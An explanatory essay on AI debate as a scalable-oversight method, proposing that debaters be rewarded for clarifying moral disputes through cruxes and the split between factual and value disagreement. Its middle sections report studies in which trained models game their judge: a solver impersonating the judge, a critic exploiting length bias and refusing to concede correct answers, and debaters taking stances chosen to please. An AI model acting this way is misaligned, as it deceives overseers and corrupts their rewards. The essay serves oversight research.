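# Rewarding AI debaters for clarifying moral disagreements instead of winning them

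## How AI debate works and what winning rewards on a moral question

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards that model. The method is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Researchers have tried it mostly on questions with known answers, in reading comprehension, science and mathematics.

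Debate is harder to apply to moral questions. Informed people who argue in good faith still disagree about euthanasia, or about what humans owe to animals, and there is no agreed list of answers to check the judge's verdict against. The winning debater still gets the reward, but it is much less clear than in mathematics what the debater learns from it.

### The game and its reward

The proposal comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who were then at OpenAI. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by raising its own chance of winning. A reward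 that goes to the debater whose side the judge chooses is a win-based reward. After training, the developers can drop the debate and keep only the model's opening answer.

Suppose two AI debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali is ahead because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater looks for the reply most likely to persuade the judge, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The debate ends when one of them has no such reply left. Irving and colleagues describe all the possible exchanges as a tree and the actual debate as one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as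 one game between two Go masters is evidence about an opening that no amateur could evaluate.

They support the picture with a result from complexity theory. A judge with a modest (polynomial) amount of computation can check an answer that comes with a short proof. Given two optimal debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One of their examples is counting the primes below some huge number. A debater states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. They repeat this with the disputed half until the two debaters disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. This kind of debate helps a weak judge only because it ends at something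 the judge can verify.

The method then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In the one experiment they measured, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. But Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a debater on the wrong side could build an argument so long and complex that the opponent had no short rebuttal to it, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) recounts.

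### Consultancy

Researchers usually measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues one side to the judge unopposed and the judge may ask it questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison, using human experts instead of models. Judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The experts, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it. Consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. They had twice as much space per turn as debaters, so that judges saw as much argument in a consultancy as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

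In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are true. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as the worst case of that situation, with a capable and possibly dishonest expert facing a judge who cannot check the expert's claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user who questions a chatbot and then decides whether to accept its answer is in much the same position as the judge.

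Comparing debate with a consultant may make debate look better than it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a consultant who must defend an answer it would not endorse may be artificially weak. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human experts with GPT-4, the difference between the two formats disappeared. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which used claims about Covid and climate change, found that model judges could gain more from a consultant than from a debate, but that debate was safer because a confident consultant on the wrong side sharply lowered their accuracy.

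### A win without an answer key

All of these figures depend on an answer key. Someone knew which digit was in the picture, or what happened in the story, and could check how often the winning side was right. Training can still run without a key. The judge still picks a side, the winner is still rewarded, and the reward may well rise. But a win then shows only that something moved the judge to that side, or that the judge started there and stayed.

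Suppose two AI debaters argue about whether a teacher should ignore a pupil's cheating in an exam, when the pupil has had a hard time and must pass to move up a year. The debater arguing for "no" might win by making the better argument, perhaps by reminding the judge of the classmates who did not cheat. It might win by putting the same considerations as its opponent into more confident and vivid prose. Or it might win because the judge already believed in strict exam rules and would have said "no" after any debate or none. The debater gets the same reward in each case, but only the first involves a skill anyone would want to train.

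On a factual question, researchers can tell these cases apart by checking the verdicts from many debates against the answer key. Rhetoric can help either side, so a judge swayed by it will be wrong often enough to show in the accuracy figures. Researchers can also neutralise prior opinion by choosing suitable material. Michael and colleagues used fiction that their judges had not read, so in 91% of debates the judge began with a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.45 to 0.55 in either answer. It is hard to find judges who are that undecided about abortion or capital punishment.

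Legal appeals give some idea of how much the advocate matters when there is no answer key. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had split. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge, each reading one argument per side. Each advocate appeared on a random side, so it should have won half the time if its identity made no difference. The stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest met the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time.

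A good advocate can win by finding points that a poor one misses, as well as through rhetoric. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran the trials both with and without showing the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker models were losing because they lacked good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the average departure from an even split was about ten percentage points in both conditions, and it changed little with other judges. This suggests that much of the gap came from presentation, although a weak advocate can also make poor use of a good point.

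Irving and colleagues anticipated that a judge's prior opinions could skew the verdict. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. The researchers conceded that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it on complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment, and they called for experiments on such questions.

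Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after a debate. Human judges became more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been instructed to hold either a true or a false general view of each topic, moved slightly further towards the view it started with. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Other models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when given the false view. The researchers could tell which shifts were improvements only because the questions had known answers.

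### Debates on subjective questions

An earlier experiment by much the same group had no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 250 scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas, and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Before any debate, they asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their view of each item five times, then again in paraphrase. They treated an answer that a model gave consistently as its belief. They discarded every item on which any of the four changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145, including the schoolteacher's dilemma.

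The four models then debated in every pairing, with three turns per side, and each also acted as a consultant. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged throughout. In sequential debates, the second speaker saw the first speaker's argument before replying, while in simultaneous debates both wrote at once. Before the sequential debates and the consultancies, a model could choose its stance after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own belief. The real judge was not given this persona and was told to be objective.

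The models frequently dropped their belief and took the stance that seemed more likely to please when they were given a description of this kind, but rarely did so without one. Nobody had trained these models on debates, so this is only a hint that a win-based reward might teach models to argue for what pleases instead of what they believe.

Each scenario was judged many times with different debaters, so Carro and colleagues could count how often the judge chose the same side. Agreement is the share of judgments that went to the side chosen more often, so it cannot fall below 50%. A judge that tossed a coin would score somewhat above 50% by luck, and further above it with fewer trials. The last column accounts for this.

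| Protocol | Judgments per scenario | Average agreement | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, and that the judge departed from them more readily in consultancy. The second conclusion is easy to believe, because nobody contradicts a consultant. Each stance had a consultant in half of the sessions, so a judge that always agreed with the consultant would have scored exactly 50%.

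But the figures measure how consistent Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts were, and we can only infer that it held those views beforehand, because the researchers did not ask it before the debates. It may have given the same verdict a dozen times because it already held that view, or because one side has the better case whoever argues it. Some of the items leave little room for doubt (one asks whether to search the internet for answers during an online exam), and the filter had already removed those on which the debaters' answers were unstable. The numbers do show that changing the debaters seldom changed the result. On questions like these, a reward for winning would depend mostly on which side a debater had, and a debater free to choose would learn to pick the side the judge favors.

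When verdicts varied, some of the causes were unrelated to the merits of the stances. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won sequential debates far more often than expected by chance. In simultaneous debates, with sides balanced, o3 won more than 70% of the time. This is compatible with a judge that gives consistent verdicts, because the statistical tests behind the comparison exclude ties, which are mostly scenarios where the same stance won regardless of who defended it.

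The debaters' own beliefs also mattered. All four models earned higher Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins, when they defended what they believed than when they argued against it. Consultants showed the same pattern. Carro and colleagues then gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same model had written about the same scenario, one supporting its belief and one opposing it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the writer's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. The models therefore won more often when defending their beliefs, even though GPT-5-chat rated their arguments for those positions as worse.

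Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief, like lying, may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. They also read the win rates as support for the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. But chatbots trained by similar methods may well hold similar moral views, so debaters may win more often when arguing for what they believe because the judge already agrees. The study cannot rule this out because its data do not include the judge's own view. Part of the split between wins and ratings may also come from using one model to decide debates and another to rate arguments. Whatever the cause, a reward for wins and a reward for rated quality would have favoured opposite behaviour in these models.

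### The case for rewarding wins

Rewarding the winner still makes sense because it gives each debater a motive to find flaws in the other's answer. A lone model trained to satisfy a judge has no such critic. The obvious way to make debate less adversarial is to reward both debaters when both are honest. Irving and colleagues considered this but thought it would make matters worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, so the debaters could both lie by agreeing on a consistent story.

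The best evidence that debate training works comes from a Google DeepMind paper published in August, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). It studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the variant of RLHF in which a model assigns the rewards. A persistent problem with RLAIF is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes and gets worse at the task. The tasks were math problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution as the solver and then a short attack on that solution as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. If a fraction *r* of the votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of *r* and the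 critic received 1 − *r*. The judge did not change during training, and these rewards did not depend on the answer key. The researchers used the key to monitor training, and also to reward a separate solver whose performance served as an approximate ceiling.

When the solver trained with only the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training these appeared in almost all its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic also taking part, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training was 72.6% for the solver alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key, so debate closed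 about 45% of the gap between training the solver alone and training with the key. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability matters more, because without a key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

However, the critic also learned bad habits from being rewarded for winning. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote at length, exploited the judge's bias towards long answers and won almost every debate. The successful runs needed limits of 50 to 150 words. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this, and the critic went from conceding often to conceding rarely. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a plainer account also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that it resorted to bold type, capitals and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They accept much of this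 behaviour, likening the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who may argue the case regardless of guilt. Only the solver's first answer is used in deployment, so the critic's conduct matters only through its effect on that answer. Still, they admit that the tricks do not inspire confidence, and that limiting the critic's length may also keep out substantive criticism.

The attorney defence works if flawed answers are easier to attack than sound ones. In mathematics they are, so even an unscrupulous critic pushes the solver towards sound solutions. On a moral question where informed people disagree, a critic may be able to attack either answer about equally well, in which case the solver's safest course is to give the answer this particular judge finds hardest to doubt. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or sycophantic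 arguments from sound reasoning. Their method of detecting reward hacking would also fail on such questions, because it looks for a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and an answer key, and there is no key. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth, which on a moral question would mean checking one judge's opinions against another's.

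The alternative is to reward debaters for how well the judge understands the dispute after the debate, whichever side the judge then takes. They would earn this reward by finding the claim on which the disagreement depends (its crux) and by showing which parts of the dispute concern facts and which concern values.

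## Finding the crux of a disagreement

In most arguments, people spend time on points that would change nobody's mind. Two people who disagree about a tax on high incomes may argue for an hour about how much money the rich would move offshore, although neither would change position whatever the answer was. The ultimate question, written U, is the one the parties finally disagree about. A crux is a claim that someone's view of U depends on, so changing their mind about the crux would change their view of U. A double crux is a claim that the two parties disagree about and that is a crux for both.

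The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique for finding such claims, also under the name double crux. Duncan Sabien, then on its staff, gave the first full public description in an essay for CFAR, to use the organisation's short name. Suppose one person believes A, that schoolchildren should wear uniforms, and another believes that they should not. They look for a statement B that meets three conditions:

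- The first person thinks B is true and the second thinks it is false.
- If the first person came to think B false, that would be enough to make them think A false.
- If the second person came to think B true, that would be enough to make them think A true.

In the essay's example, B is the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

People who want to win an argument have good reason to hide their cruxes. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center's handbook, describes someone who hides the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping the opponent will waste time on the other ten. Each side then has to guess what the other's view depends on, although each knows its own view far better. An AI debater rewarded for winning has the same incentive to draw attention away from its weakest claim.

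### The procedure and its goal

The handbook gives five steps. First, the two people find a disagreement, which may be only a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. Second, they make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. For example, they might replace the question of whether someone should be more outgoing with whether that person should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday. Third, they look for double cruxes, either by listing their own cruxes separately and comparing the lists, or by asking aloud what would change each person's mind. Fourth, they test a candidate by imagining it settled each way and checking whether they would change their minds. Finally, they repeat the process with the double crux in place of the original disagreement, until they reach something that research or an experiment could settle.

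Finding a double crux is the hard part, and the CFAR essay says its instructions for doing so are weak. Eli Tyre, who has taught the technique more than anyone else at the Center, breaks the search into four moves in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. In his deliberately silly example, a facilitator helps two people who disagree about tea. Barbra thinks nobody should drink it because it causes cancer. The facilitator checks that this is what she means, then asks whether she would be happy for people to drink tea if it did not cause cancer. She would, so the claim that tea causes cancer is a crux for her. The facilitator then asks Alex, who loves tea, whether he thinks it causes cancer and whether he would turn against it if it did. Alex doesn't believe the claim but would turn against tea if it were true, so the claim is a double crux.

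In real conversations, any one of these moves can take a quarter of an hour, and some people will not entertain the hypothetical. When asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism, they are likely to reply that vaccines do not cause autism. Tyre adds that people hesitate to admit in public that a claim would change their minds if it were true, because a casual listener may think they agree with it.

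Sabien counts finding a double crux as success, even though the two people still disagree about tea or uniforms. The goal is for both to accept the same if-then statements: if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if they do not, schools should not. Two people often cannot find out whether uniforms prevent bullying just by talking, but they can work out that this is what they need to know. People can also reach agreement for bad reasons, because one of them is tired or the other is a better talker. The if-then goal is especially attractive for moral questions because it can be checked without an answer key, by asking each person whether they accept both statements.

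If A is false whenever B is false, and true whenever B is true, then A and B are equivalent, and one reader of the original essay asked how B could then explain anything about A. But they are equivalent only given everything else the two people agree on, such as that bullying is bad. B helps if it is easier to investigate than A, but the three conditions don't guarantee that it will be. One of Tyre's trainees, arguing about whether advertising does more harm than good, found a double crux in how bad its harms are, which was much the same disagreement in other words. The CFAR essay recommends that B be more concrete than A, but does not require it. A scheme that rewards AI debaters for finding cruxes should require it, because restating the question is the easiest way to meet the definition.

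### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about U, the claim that assisted dying should be legal for people whose illness is incurable but not terminal. Ana's credence in U is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.30. A candidate crux, C, is the claim that legalisation materially increases requests made under family or financial pressure. Ana doubts C and Ben thinks it likely. The last two columns give the credence in U that each would have after learning whether C is true.

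| | Credence in C | Credence in U now | Credence in U if C is true | Credence in U if C is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

C is a double crux because Ana and Ben disagree about it and each would change sides on learning that the other was right. If legalisation materially increases pressured requests, Ana drops below 0.5 and joins Ben in opposing it. If it does not, Ben rises above 0.5 and joins Ana in supporting it. They can therefore agree, before looking at any statistics from countries with such a law, that legalisation should not happen if it materially increases pressured requests and should happen if it does not.

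Whether C turns out to be true or false, Ana would still be 0.25 more confident in U than Ben, down from 0.50 now. They must also disagree about something else, perhaps how much weight to give a person's own wish to die.

Another claim, D, is that most people who ask for an assisted death because of an incurable illness would no longer want one after a year of good care. Ana thinks this unlikely, but her support for legalisation depends on the requests being lasting. If D were true, her credence in U would fall to 0.44, and if it were false, it would rise to 0.92. Ben worries about pressure, which can last as long as an illness does, so his credence would be 0.28 if D were true and 0.33 if it were false. D is therefore a crux for Ana only. She and Ben might well disagree about D, but if she convinced him that it was false, he would still oppose legalisation.

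A one-sided crux can still be worth discussing. If Ben is right about D, Ana will change her mind, and the two will be closer to agreement. The CFAR essay says that when only one person can find clear cruxes, it is fine to focus on those. But a judge who heard a debate about D alone would learn what Ana's view depends on and almost nothing about Ben's.

### From yes or no to more or less

The original definition treats belief as all or nothing, so Ana and Ben fit it only if a credence below 0.5 counts as thinking something false. This threshold produces strange results. A claim that would lower someone's credence from 0.51 to 0.49 would be a crux, but one that would lower it from 0.99 to 0.55 would not.

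Taken strictly, the definition also implies that nobody can consistently be surer of U than of the crux, because U must be false whenever the crux is false. For example, someone might be 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and name as a crux the claim that it would cause a recession, of which they are 60% sure. They think there is a 40% chance that the crux is false, in which case the tax rise would not be bad, so they can be at most 60% sure that it would be. A critic of the technique predicted in 2017 that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by practised users would break this rule. If so, what these people call cruxes are just strong reasons, and they are also relying on other reasons.

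Teachers of the technique have largely accepted the point, but reply that in practice a crux is a matter of degree. Someone with a dozen reasons for a belief can still say which one, if it turned out to be wrong, would shift the belief most. On this view, a claim is a crux for someone to the extent that their credence in U depends on whether the claim is true. The difference between the last two columns of the table measures this dependence. It is 0.50 for both Ana and Ben, but 0.05 for Ben on D.

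The critic answered that the graded definition gives up what was distinctive about cruxes, since people can be told to look for the most important "reasons" or "considerations" without any special vocabulary. That may be right as advice for people having a conversation, but a reward has to be a number, and the graded definition provides one. Someone must then decide how large a shift is large enough, which the all-or-nothing definition seemed to avoid.

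A claim can produce a large shift in someone's credence without being their reason for their view, as a comment on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* observes. Suppose Ana learned that most doctors who had worked under such laws had come to regret them. Her credence in U might fall sharply, even though her support for legalisation never rested on what doctors thought. She would have evidence that she had gone wrong somewhere, but she wouldn't know where. A debater who raised the doctors' regret could change Ana's credence without explaining why she believes what she does.

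Researchers who apply the idea to AI models have changed the definition again. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a sub-question that a model answers differently in separate attempts at one problem, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines it as a disputed premise, inference or sub-question found where two models' arguments differ. This definition does not require that settling the point would change either model's answer, so it covers many claims that are not cruxes by Ana and Ben's standard.

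### Beliefs with several sufficient reasons

The same critic's main objection is that cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people disagree, and double cruxes are much rarer. An atheist who decided that evil was no argument against God would probably remain an atheist for other reasons, and a believer who decided that it was a good argument would probably still believe. These two people can identify the most important argument between them and still find that neither's view depends on it.

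Whether this is right about a particular belief depends on how the reasons for it combine. One instructor at the Center gave the example of a man who favours raising the top rate of tax because he thinks inequality is too high, the increase would do little economic damage, and the government would spend the money well. If he needs all three reasons to favour the increase, each one is a crux. The objection is about people for whom any one of the reasons would be enough.

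Suppose a third person, Dora, opposes legalising assisted dying in cases like these for three reasons. Like Ben, she thinks it would increase pressured requests. She also thinks that a doctor must never intentionally end a patient's life, and that such a law would leave disabled people feeling that others value their lives less. Any one of these reasons would be enough for her, and she would support legalisation if all three were wrong. Her credence in each is 0.8, and they are independent. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so her credence that legalisation would be wrong is 0.992. If Ana proves to her that legalisation does not increase pressured requests, Dora still has two reasons and her credence falls only to 0.96. If Ana then disproves a second reason, it falls to 0.80. Dora would change her mind only if she lost the third reason too. If she instead needed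 all three reasons to oppose legalisation, her credence would start at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and would fall to zero if she lost any one of them.

So C is a crux for Ben but not for Dora, although she is surer of it than he is. Her other two reasons aren't cruxes for her either. This is true under both the strict and graded definitions, since no single reason can change her confidence in the conclusion by more than about 0.03. Moral beliefs are especially likely to have this structure, because considerations of harm, rights and fairness often support the same conclusion.

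One reply from people who teach the technique is that people like Dora are less common than they appear. On this view, most people were convinced by one consideration and collected the others afterwards, partly because a list of twenty reasons is more impressive than a single reason. This may well be true of many people, and asking Dora to imagine each reason failing is a sensible way to find out whether it is true of her. But if she does this honestly and still opposes legalisation each time, the search has ended without finding a crux.

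Tyre's more interesting reply was that separate reasons often depend on one unstated assumption. Someone may have many grounds for believing that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them become irrelevant if that person turns out to be on the Moon. Dora's reasons might share an assumption too. Her worries about pressure and about disabled people could both depend on a belief that no safeguard can protect vulnerable people from the attitudes of those around them. But it is hard to see how her view of what doctors must never do could depend on that belief.

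Dora could also bundle her three reasons into a single claim, that at least one of them is sound. That claim is a crux for her by construction, and Ana presumably denies it. But settling it in Ana's favour would take three separate arguments, two of them about quite different things from the one Ana is having with Ben. The CFAR essay allows for someone with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough. It advises the pair to say so and then carry on however seems best, but gives no method for doing so.

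Tyre describes a conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests in which he asked the other person whether they would feel differently if the movement's leaders were mistaken about how to bring about social change. The conversation drifted away from the question twice. When they looked at why, they found that the other person valued the protests partly as a strategy and partly as an expression of pain that Black Americans had endured for decades. A mistake about strategy was therefore not a crux, because it affected only one of these reasons. Tyre says that he had been thinking of the protests only as strategy, and that this discovery changed his own picture of them.

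The objection therefore shows that not every disagreement has a double crux, and a reward that assumes otherwise would encourage debaters to invent one. An accurate description of Dora's position would have to say that she has three reasons, each sufficient on its own, and that Ana must answer all three. A judge would learn more from that description than from any single claim about pressured requests, but a scoring rule based only on how far one claim would move Dora would give it almost no credit.

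The critic went further and argued that people should worry if they find a single crux for a controversial belief. Experts on such questions usually agree about which way each piece of evidence points but disagree about how much weight to give it. Someone whose view depends on one claim has probably given that claim too much weight, and two people who settle it together may end up agreeing on a mistaken view. One of the technique's teachers conceded part of this, saying that people who already reason carefully would probably benefit less from it. In an AI debate, a debater may lead the judge to treat a question as simpler than it is by presenting one claim as decisive when experts would not.

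### Does the technique work?

The evidence for the technique is anecdotal. The handbook chapter describes it as tentative and says it has not been formally studied. Its teachers point to the several hundred people who have learned it at workshops, many of whom found it useful. The critic, who had worked in public health, replied that alternative medicine can produce far more satisfied customers. The people who judged the technique a success had often invented it or taught it for a living, and its students had paid a lot to attend, enjoyed the company and had a motive to believe the money was well spent.

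The Center's instructors asked 124 workshop participants to pair up, find something they disagreed about and try the technique for about 20 minutes, with staff nearby to help. Afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.6 among the other participants. Double cruxes therefore seem less rare than the critic supposed. But the participants chose their own disagreements and decided for themselves whether they had found a double crux, and no comparison group talked for 20 minutes without the technique.

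At one workshop, instructors taught double crux to half of the participants while the other half discussed how arguments go wrong and what a good one looks like. When the participants later tried to resolve disagreements, the double crux group did noticeably better. The instructors published no figures, and they noted that only the double crux group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, which alone might explain the difference.

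*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposes a trial in which pairs of strangers who disagree about a factual question would discuss it for at least half an hour. Beforehand, the experimenter would randomly assign each pair to receive no advice, general advice on useful conversation, or a short online course in double crux. The trial would measure how much closer each pair's credences came to each other and how far each person moved towards the right answer. For example, a move from 0.5 to 0.8 in someone's credence in that answer is a move from even odds to four to one, which counts as two bits of evidence. The plan was to begin with about 30 people in each group, but no results appear to have followed.

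Even a successful trial of this design would not show whether the method works for moral disagreements. Without a right answer to check against, a moral trial could measure only convergence, which was not Sabien's goal. Ana and Ben could accept the same two if-then statements without changing their credences at all, and their result would count as a failure.

Reports from users suggest that the technique most often stalls on moral disagreements. According to the handbook, two people who are both moral and intelligent must have different underlying beliefs if they disagree. But they may instead accept the same facts and care about different things. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* describes practice sessions in which people found that they had very different intuitions about whether it matters more to prevent suffering, protect freedom or accomplish interesting things,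 and could make little progress. One reader replied that he had twice tried to discuss a practical problem and ended up arguing about how to add together the welfare of different people, even though everyone involved was a utilitarian.

Others thought he had succeeded without noticing. If the two sides of the abortion debate could trace their dispute to a difference between ethical theories, one of them wrote, that would be far better than the contempt they have for each other now. The critic preferred a method he had learned from watching skilled philosophers, in which each person offers their strongest considerations and the pair then discuss whichever ones are most likely to change somebody's credence. Under this method, a utilitarian and someone who believes in absolute moral rules may know that their theories are a double crux for euthanasia but talk about something else, because neither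 will give up a whole ethical theory in an afternoon. That is sensible if they want to change each other's minds, but a judge trying to understand why they disagree still needs to hear that their ethical theories differ.

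## Separating empirical, evaluative and verbal disagreement

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about assisted dying, and would still disagree after learning whether legalisation increases pressured requests. Their remaining disagreement might be about other facts, about values, or only about the meaning of a word such as "pressure". A judge should respond differently in each case, because more evidence can settle a question of fact but not a difference in values, and two people who merely use a word differently may have nothing to settle. A debater rewarded for explaining a dispute would therefore have to separate these kinds of disagreement, and the judge would need some way to check that the debater had separated them correctly.

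### Belief and attitude

The philosopher C. L. Stevenson opened *Ethics and Language* (1944) by distinguishing disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when they believe things that cannot both be true, as when a couple remember different months for their anniversary. They disagree in attitude when they want things that cannot both happen. In one of his examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Injury statistics would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the risk.

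Most moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. A union that demands higher wages and a company that refuses them want incompatible things, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company can afford. Stevenson thought the clash of attitudes made such a dispute a moral one. The moral issue would remain if the two sides agreed on every fact but still wanted different wages, and it would end if they came to want the same wage, even if they never agreed about the cost of living.

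Attitudes also determine which facts are relevant, according to an Oxford University Press summary of one of Stevenson's essays. The cost of living matters to the wage dispute only if somebody's support for a rise depends on it. This is close to the idea that a factual claim is worth discussing only if it is a crux for someone.

People can also disagree *about* attitudes, which Stevenson counted as disagreement in belief. If Ana says that most incurably ill patients want the law changed and Ben doubts it, their disagreement is empirical, meaning that it is about how the world is and observation, such as a survey, could in principle settle it. An evaluative claim is about what is good, right or more important, and observation alone does not settle it. A debater who sorted claims by looking for words like "want" and "value" would misclassify Ana's claim as evaluative.

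### Supposing the same facts

Stevenson's remark about two sides who agree on every fact suggests a test, which can be called the shared-facts test:

1. The debater lists the factual claims that bear on the ultimate question.
2. The debater writes one possible answer to each of them on a fact sheet. The answers need not be true.
3. Each party supposes that the sheet is accurate and gives a view of the ultimate question.
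4. If their views differ, each party explains why. If the explanation includes a factual claim that is not on the sheet, the debater adds an answer to it and the parties try again.
5. When nobody can name another factual difference, the disagreement that remains is the evaluative residue, provided that both parties use their words in the same sense.

Ana and Ben's sheet might begin with the statement that legalisation does not materially increase pressured requests. When Ben assumes this is true, he switches to supporting the law, but he is still less sure of it than Ana. This difference can't yet be called evaluative, because they may be making different assumptions about how long a wish to die lasts. The debater therefore adds the statement that most people who ask to die would still want to after a year of good care, and then the statement that doctors would treat everyone else as well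 as before.

Suppose that Ben still has doubts about the law. He says that a state should not help to end a life that could go on for decades, even if the person freely wants to die. Ana says that this is for the person to decide. Neither now relies on a fact that the other denies, so their remaining disagreement is evaluative. They disagree about what matters more.

The debater should also vary the facts on the sheet. If nobody asks to die under pressure, Ana and Ben never have to weigh the interests of pressured patients against those of patients who freely want to die. By gradually raising the share of requests that result from pressure, the debater might find that Ana turns against the law when it reaches one in ten, and Ben when it reaches one in fifty. Those two figures reveal more about their values than saying that Ana believes in autonomy and Ben in protecting the vulnerable, since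 each of them believes in both.

A judge can check this sorting without deciding who is right about assisted dying. The opposing debater can look for a relevant fact that the sheet leaves out. If Ana and Ben agree once it is added, their disagreement was empirical. One omitted fact can therefore refute the label "evaluative", but nothing can confirm it, because no sheet includes every relevant fact. When a debater reports what opponents of assisted dying would think if the facts were different, the judge should also find out whether the debater asked any of them or is guessing.

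### Dropping the contested word

Ana and Ben can suppose the same facts only if they read the sheet in the same way. The philosopher David Chalmers has a method for finding out whether they do. In *Verbal Disputes*, he calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. The most famous example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People who argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to dispute once they distinguish two senses of "go round". He does go round the squirrel if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

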